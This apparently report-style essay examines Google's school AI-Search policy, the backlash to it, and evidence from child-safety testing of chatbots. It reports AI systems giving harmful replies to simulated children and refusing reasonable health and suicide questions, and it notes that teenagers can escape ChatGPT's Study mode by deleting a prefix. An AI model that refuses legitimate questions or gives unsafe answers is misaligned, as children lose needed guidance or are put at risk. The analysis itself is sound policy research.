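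On November 3 Google announced that it would reverse the default for K-12 accounts. From early 2027, Gemini, its related classroom tools and Google Search will all be off until an administrator turns them on (ABC News, *Google will cut off search access for students*, 2026). Google says that AI is now part of Search, so a school that refuses the AI must also give up Search. Its pupils would see a message from the school saying that Search is unavailable (McNeal, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, 2026). In the same announcement, Google said it was adding Guided Learning, the question-and-hint mode it had tested in Sierra Leone, to Search and Classroom.

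Google has clarified that schools can disable the Gemini chatbot and keep Search, but can't keep Search without its AI features, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1. Early reports had given the impression of a much broader demand, that schools accept every AI tool to keep Search. The actual requirement is still a problem for New York City, whose moratorium covers any software with student-facing generative AI. Under the rule the city applies to other products, it would have to hide the AI summaries or drop Google Search through 8th grade.

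Mayor Zohran Mamdani accused Google of "trying to use its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". On November 9, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that the company reverse the policy (CBS News, *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*, 2026). He wanted schools to be able to switch off AI without losing Search, and asked for research on the safety of the AI features and their effects on students' mental health (EconoTimes, *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls*, 2026). Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, called the policy a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, 2026).

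The Alphabet Workers Union also raised concerns about the bundling from inside the company (Washenko, *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*, 2026). On December 1, Democratic lawmakers urged the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate whether Google was breaking antitrust law (Common Dreams, *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort*, 2026). Markey had given Google until November 30 to answer, and no reply had become public by early December.

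In Google's defence, some education nonprofits that campaign for responsible technology told Rubin that districts had asked for an off switch, and that Google had finally provided one but explained it badly. In August, Google's critics had also wanted AI turned off by default. It is harder to judge from outside whether Google can separate AI from Search. AI may well help to rank the results in ways that nobody can remove, but the summaries at the top of the page can be hidden, as several districts and companies were already doing.

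Fairfax County, Virginia, built a browser plug-in that removes AI answers from pupils' search results. Niles, a small Michigan district, posted a similar free tool online for any school to install, with instructions for stopping pupils from turning it off. Los Angeles has disabled AI Overviews, reportedly with another company's app. Securly, a web filter company, announced on November 4 that it now blocked both AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Its chief executive, Tammy Wincup, was surprised by the outcry because filter companies had been "having to hack all of these pieces" for decades to make them suitable for schools.

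These tools keep the ordinary search results, so they overblock much less than turning off Search would, but they can underblock. According to the instructions for the Niles tool, Google often changes its search page, and each change can let the summaries back in until someone updates the code. A large district has programmers for this and a small one may have to pay a filter company, so the cost of the choice falls on schools. The workarounds also may not satisfy a district that has promised parents no generative AI, since Search itself would have to stay on.

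The closest precedent is the funding condition in the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which few schools could afford to refuse. Google's condition, that districts using Search accept its AI features, is weaker because a district can switch to another search engine without losing its internet connection. Rubin reports that in November, New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering a switch. Most districts are much smaller and have less time to test alternatives, so they will probably turn Search on and accept the AI features.

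The new default is therefore less protective than it looks. Britain's design code made teenagers' accounts private, and because they lost nothing by it, most had no reason to change the setting. If a school leaves Google's new default alone, its pupils won't be able to search in early 2027. Administrators will have to act quickly, and the easiest way to restore Search is to accept the AI features. A product rule requiring search services for schools to offer results without AI summaries would solve this for every district at once, and Markey's request is effectively a voluntary version of it.

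### Reviews, appeals and end dates

Unlike CIPA, some of the new rules include a review or an end date.

| Rule | Evaluation | Appeal | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | A coalition's report, due April 2027, and a limited evaluation of the pilots | No formal route, though families can raise concerns with the school | End of the 2026–27 school year |
| Los Angeles | The district says it will keep evaluating digital tools | None announced | End of the 2026–27 school year |
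| Norway | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| California's SB 243 | Companies report crisis referrals each year from July 2027 | Lawsuits | None |
| England | Suppliers publish a plan with outcome measures | Complaints to the supplier | None, but the department may revise the standards as evidence arrives |

New York's arrangements are the most promising of any of the bans', but the timetable is tight. The state tests pupils in grades 3 to 8 in the spring, so the coalition will probably report before it can see any scores from the moratorium year. The city also has not announced a survey of how much pupils used AI before September 2026, at school or at home. Without one, the coalition can describe the moratorium and collect opinions about it, but it cannot measure what changed.

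The pilots could still produce good evidence. Any high school may apply, and the city reviews applications case by case, so the chosen schools may be the keenest or best organised. If more schools apply than the city can take, it could choose among them by lottery, as Peru's government did with its laptops, and compare the winners with the rest. The city now reviews software only for privacy and security, but says it wants to add tests of bias and teaching value.

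California requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but that figure may not be useful. Like GoGuardian's count of alerts, it doesn't measure how many people would have been safe anyway. A rising number of referrals could mean that chatbots are detecting more of the children in danger, that more children are in danger, or that the software has become more sensitive.

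England's approach could produce better evidence if suppliers take it seriously. Under it, each supplier should publish a child-development impact plan that states its design hypotheses, how it will measure outcomes and when it will review them. The FCC asked nothing comparable of American schools. But suppliers choose their own measures, and developers' studies tend to favour their own products.

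Appeals are the least developed part of each of these rules. In New York, a parent who thinks a banned tool helped their child can speak to the principal, a school committee or the local education council, but the city describes no procedure that ends in a decision. Camdenton's unblocking requests showed how much its filter overblocked. If New York recorded which AI tools families and teachers asked to have back, and why, it would learn which parts of the ban were too broad before deciding whether to renew it.

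## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Using the record of filters, laptops and phone bans to predict how AI rules will turn out depends on an argument from precedent:

1. Children meet AI in much the same way as they met the web and school devices.
2. Schools and the companies that supply them face the same incentives as before.
3. So the kinds of rule that worked or failed then will work or fail again.

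Parts of the comparison hold up well. For example, pupils can still get round a school's restrictions with a phone. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) quotes an Ohio high school principal who said nearly all the school's pupils already had access to Gemini through their smartphones.

But the conclusion would be too strong even if both premises were true. Nobody measured how much pornography CIPA's filters kept from pupils, so their record is some evidence that Los Angeles's block on AI will catch too much, but it can't show how much harm the block will prevent. The mechanism that makes a rule work may also be missing with AI. Phone bans reduce phone use partly because staff can see a phone, but a teacher at the front of the room can't easily see whether a pupil is reading a website or an AI summary of it.

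### Answers that nobody can check in advance

A web filter allows or blocks a page based on its address. The page usually exists before a pupil asks for it, so a filter company can review and label it, and a parent can object to the label. A chatbot writes its answer when the pupil asks, and may write a different one for the next pupil.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) tested AI Overviews and AI Mode in more than 2,600 interactions between May 19 and July 1, 2026. The test accounts were set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, with Google's filter for explicit content switched on. When researchers repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeats produced materially different answers, for example in accuracy or depth. A teacher who tries a question before class therefore can't be sure pupils will get the same answer.

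The researchers also tested both features with mental health prompts, 214 of which they judged to clearly call for a hotline or medical referral. AI Overviews gave a referral 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%, both below the group's minimum standard of 95%. When a tester wrote about feeling like a burden to their family, AI Mode returned only links, including two to forums where people discuss suicide. Some replies encouraged risky behaviour. For example, AI Mode congratulated the user after the 11-year-old's account mentioned celebrating with cannabis.

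AI Mode also completed all 180 maths problem sets and humanities essays that testers gave it. Both features did well on about 500 prompts about romantic attachment and related subjects, generally making clear that they were AI and directing lonely users towards other people.

*Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) reports that Google disputes the findings, saying it could not replicate many of the results and that its own tests produced better answers. A spokesman called the queries "ambiguous and contrived". Google also argued that assuming a user was in crisis could itself do harm.

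If answers change from one search to the next, a child might still get a reply that Google failed to reproduce. The percentages are better evidence than the examples, though, because a single alarming reply doesn't show how common such replies are. Google is right that the researchers chose queries to find problems, and 58% is not the success rate for ordinary searches. That matters less for homework, because a pupil who uploads a worksheet and asks for answers is making a clear request.

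Common Sense Media responds to concerns about false alarms by citing research that offering crisis resources to people who don't need them is harmless. But those studies tested a slightly different question, whether asking people about suicide harms them. Common Sense Media reports how often the features missed a crisis, but not how often they offered a hotline to someone who didn't need one. Counting only misses encourages the same excessive caution that CIPA encourages in web filters.

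There are other reasons to be cautious about the findings. The researchers used consumer accounts instead of school ones, although The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk" to students* reports that Google confirmed the AI experience is the same for all users. Common Sense Media also campaigns to let schools turn these features off, and its testing institute takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it rates.

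### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A web page's content doesn't usually depend on what the pupil read before it, so a filter can treat each request separately. In a chat, messages that each look harmless can together be a warning sign. Common Sense Media (2025) tested how four chatbots responded to teenagers' mental health problems and found that they often failed to connect signs of a crisis spread across a conversation.

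Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (2026) found the same weakness in Google's chatbot for schools, which it rated high risk in January. Gemini could spot clear signs of a crisis in short exchanges but was less reliable in long ones. In one test it correctly identified signs of delusion, then dropped the subject when the tester insisted nothing was wrong. In another it responded appropriately to a statement about self-harm, then listed poisonous household chemicals in the next exchange. Gemini does end conversations it classes as unsafe, which limits how far a long chat can drift.

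*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents a test of how well AI models answer children aged 7 to 11. When an AI system played a child who kept asking follow-up questions, the quality of the replies fell by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale. Because AI both played the child and marked the answers, the test shows that long conversations are a weak point but not how often real children encounter this problem.

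Every reply from a chatbot could be acceptable on its own, and an hour of conversation could still be bad for a child. An inspector therefore can't check a chatbot the way EFF checked filters, by looking at blocked pages one at a time.

### AI inside products that schools already use

Peru's government chose to buy laptops, and districts chose their filters and monitoring software, but AI can arrive as an update to a product a school chose years ago. Google's August change added a Gemini tab to Google Classroom for pupils of all ages in districts that had already given them access to the Gemini app or a related tool. The Ohio principal learned about it from a news story.

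Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools now have to manage new technology "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it." Common Sense Media called the change a default to "adoption, rather than permission". This reverses the usual order, in which staff evaluate a tool before pupils get it. Klein (2026) writes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that turning off generative AI across a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible.

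This is not inherent to AI, because other companies chose differently. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school pupils, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 or over. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students, and Anthropic bars minors from its Claude chatbot. Google's incentives are also familiar, because Edmodo and the makers of the Los Angeles iPads wanted to reach classrooms too. But a supplier already inside the school no longer needs a new contract to do so.

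Administrators also have less choice than they had with web filters, which offer dozens of categories. With Gemini for schools, administrators can decide who has access and mark users as under 18, but they can't switch off conversations about mental health. The under-18 setting gives a kindergartner and a 17-year-old the same replies, on average at an 11th-grade reading level.

Companies may be becoming more legally responsible for the answers their products give. A company whose search engine only lists links can argue that someone else wrote the pages. In April, a German court treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements and held the company liable for them, according to The Next Web. If other courts agree, companies will have a stronger reason to prevent harmful answers, and probably also to refuse harmless questions.

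### Tests that go out of date

Researchers could follow Peru's laptops for ten years because the laptops hardly changed, but AI products change within months. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on August 18, 2026, while Common Sense Media was working on *ChatGPT for Teens*. Its researchers had already finished one round of tests, so they ran the same prompts again on teenagers' accounts, for more than 4,000 prompts in all.

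One result got worse after the teen version launched. With Study mode, the tutoring feature, switched off, ChatGPT completed about 80% of homework assignments before the launch and 100% (80 of 80) afterwards. The new version usually showed a reminder suggesting Study mode, but pupils could ignore it. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds, so it isn't clear that the teen version caused the difference.

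Because AI products change quickly, companies can dismiss bad test results as out of date. *AI chatbots fail teen mental health tests*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that after four chatbots were tested in 2025, some of the makers replied that the tests had come before important safety updates. They may have been right, but companies can give the same reply after every test. Before Common Sense Media published its search report, Google told the group that it had made changes to address some of the prompts in it. Repeating the same test every few months, as the group asks Google to do, would show whether such updates work.

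Research on how pupils behave should stay relevant longer than research on what a particular model answers. For example, pupils in Tennessee seldom asked their AI tutor for help, and a better model might not have changed that.

### The case that AI is easier to govern

Unlike a filter that blocks a whole category, a language model can sometimes distinguish research for a health essay from a sign that a child needs help. In Common Sense Media's search tests, a tester looked up extreme weight loss and then asked about a red mark on their knuckles. AI Overviews suggested skin conditions, while AI Mode used the earlier searches to identify the mark as a sign of habitual purging and urged the user to get emergency care. AI Mode also gave a hotline or medical referral in 96% of the tests on suicidal thoughts, while AI Overviews detected 71% of explicit statements and about half of indirect ones.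 Google therefore already has a better tool than the one it shows at the top of the search page. However, AI Mode reduces privacy because it has to keep track of what a child searched for earlier.

Makers can also change a product everywhere at once, as YouTube did with advertising on children's videos. When Arif and colleagues told 13 AI models in one sentence that they were answering a child aged 7 to 11, every model's score rose, by an average of 1.67 points on the five-point scale. Some improvement was to be expected because the scale rewards replies that suit young children, but no web filter could be adapted to an age group with one sentence.

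*MinorBench* (2025) shows how much a model's standing instructions matter. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, refused 4.3% of 299 prompts that the benchmark classed as unsafe for children. Under another set, it refused 97%. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that the average model failed in nearly half of child safety scenarios, but that results varied between companies. Poor results therefore depend partly on companies' choices, which is an argument for product rules.

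Central control depends on controls that work. ChatGPT lets parents set Study Hours, during which a teenager's new chats begin in Study mode, but the teenager can leave that mode by deleting a prefix from the message. ChatGPT can also alert a linked parent when a conversation suggests a serious danger. Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts begin only about three hours after accounts are linked, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

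### Refusing too much

A chatbot refusing a reasonable question is the same error as a filter blocking a sexual health site. The available figures cover only parts of this problem, and nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots refuse ordinary health questions because the user is under 18.

Models rarely refuse general medical questions, but they refuse questions on sensitive subjects more often. *HealMed* (2026) put general medical questions to four models in nine languages, and the most cautious model refused 0.44% of them. In tests by Arif and colleagues, 25% of 6,500 replies to children's questions were refusals without adequate guidance, as were 84% of replies to questions about self-harm. The questions gave no sign that a child was asking, so the models were not refusing because of the user's age. They may have been right to withhold information in some cases, but they still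 left the child without adequate guidance.

Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* describes tests in which Gemini was the least likely of the chatbots to answer questions about suicide, including requests for basic statistics. One researcher thought Google might have "gone overboard". Age can also trigger a refusal. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had a small open model answer an abortion survey as 627 invented women. The model refused for 8% to 10% of them, sometimes on the grounds that the prompt "involves a minor".

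For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues showed simulated conversations to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. The practitioners wanted chatbots to find out more about the situation, explain the risks and direct the young person to someone they trust. A refusal can discourage a child who was already reluctant to ask for help. The interviews record what experienced practitioners consider helpful, and the study did not track what happened to any child.

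Cha and colleagues also object that tests of child safety often count a refusal as a success. They cite a question about what happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party, which MinorBench treats as unsuitable for a classroom chatbot but a teenager might have good reason to ask. The 97% refusal rate may therefore include many unnecessary refusals. A company that trains its product to do well on such a test has a reason to make it refuse too much.

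However, an AI system can replace a harmful answer with a safer one instead of refusing, whereas a web filter could only show a page or block it. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites unsafe or refusing replies into guidance suited to teenagers and leaves acceptable ones alone. The system substantially reduced both unsafe replies and refusals.

### Guessing who is a child

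A company must know a child's age before its chatbot can adjust its answers to suit. Websites mostly asked for a birth date, and many children lied. Chatbot companies have started to estimate age instead. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced software that identifies accounts likely to belong to someone under 18 from clues such as when the account is active and which topics the user discusses. Adults wrongly classed as teenagers can verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

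Common Sense Media tested whether the chatbot's software would move accounts registered to 19-year-olds to the teen version. Over many days none moved, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The software also considers how long an account has existed, so it might have switched them eventually. Until then, a child who gave a false age would have had the adult version, as children on Facebook did.

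People also find it hard to tell from a conversation whether a minor is taking part. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), 50 adults made this judgment on a set of 40 conversations, chosen to be mostly difficult. They were right 73% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on borderline cases, little better than guessing.

Voices may reveal more about a user's age. In the largest test in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), Google's Gemini wrongly judged children to be over 13 in about 6% of its answers, and Nvidia's Nemotron did so in about 17%. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no usable answer to any of the 756 requests. A service relying on GPT-4o would have blocked every child if it treated a missing answer as meaning the speaker was a child, and let every child through if it assumed the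 speaker was an adult.

The software can also mistake adults for teenagers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million are adults and the software misclassified 1% of them, nine million adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

Schools know their pupils' ages, but that helps only if the product uses them. Google has the ages of signed-in users, yet Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference between what Google's AI search features gave an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old.

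### Which older lessons carry over

Findings about how people behave carry over best, because they don't depend on how a filter or laptop works. Schools will mostly leave defaults alone, children will give a false age if it gets them in, and technology that schools provide without planning lessons around it will add little to learning. The last finding applies to Guided Learning, Gemini's question-and-hint mode, because pupils using the school version can switch it off at any time, and Common Sense Media found that it will write whole essays when asked.

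Remedies for web filtering that depend on a fixed list don't work well for AI. Unblocking the Internet Archive once would give a class permanent access to Emily Dickinson's letters, and parents can check a published block list to see what their children can't view. But approving an AI product covers only the version that existed that day, and nobody can publish a list of answers it hasn't written yet. Schools can still publish the product's settings and the results of repeated tests, which describe its usual behaviour but can't establish what it will tell a particular child.

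Appeals are harder because a family that complains about an AI search answer may be unable to reproduce it, and Common Sense Media points out that nobody keeps a copy. Gemini for schools does keep transcripts that administrators can review, so a school could check what a pupil saw. But the school would then hold a store of children's private conversations, much like the one Vancouver's schools accidentally exposed.
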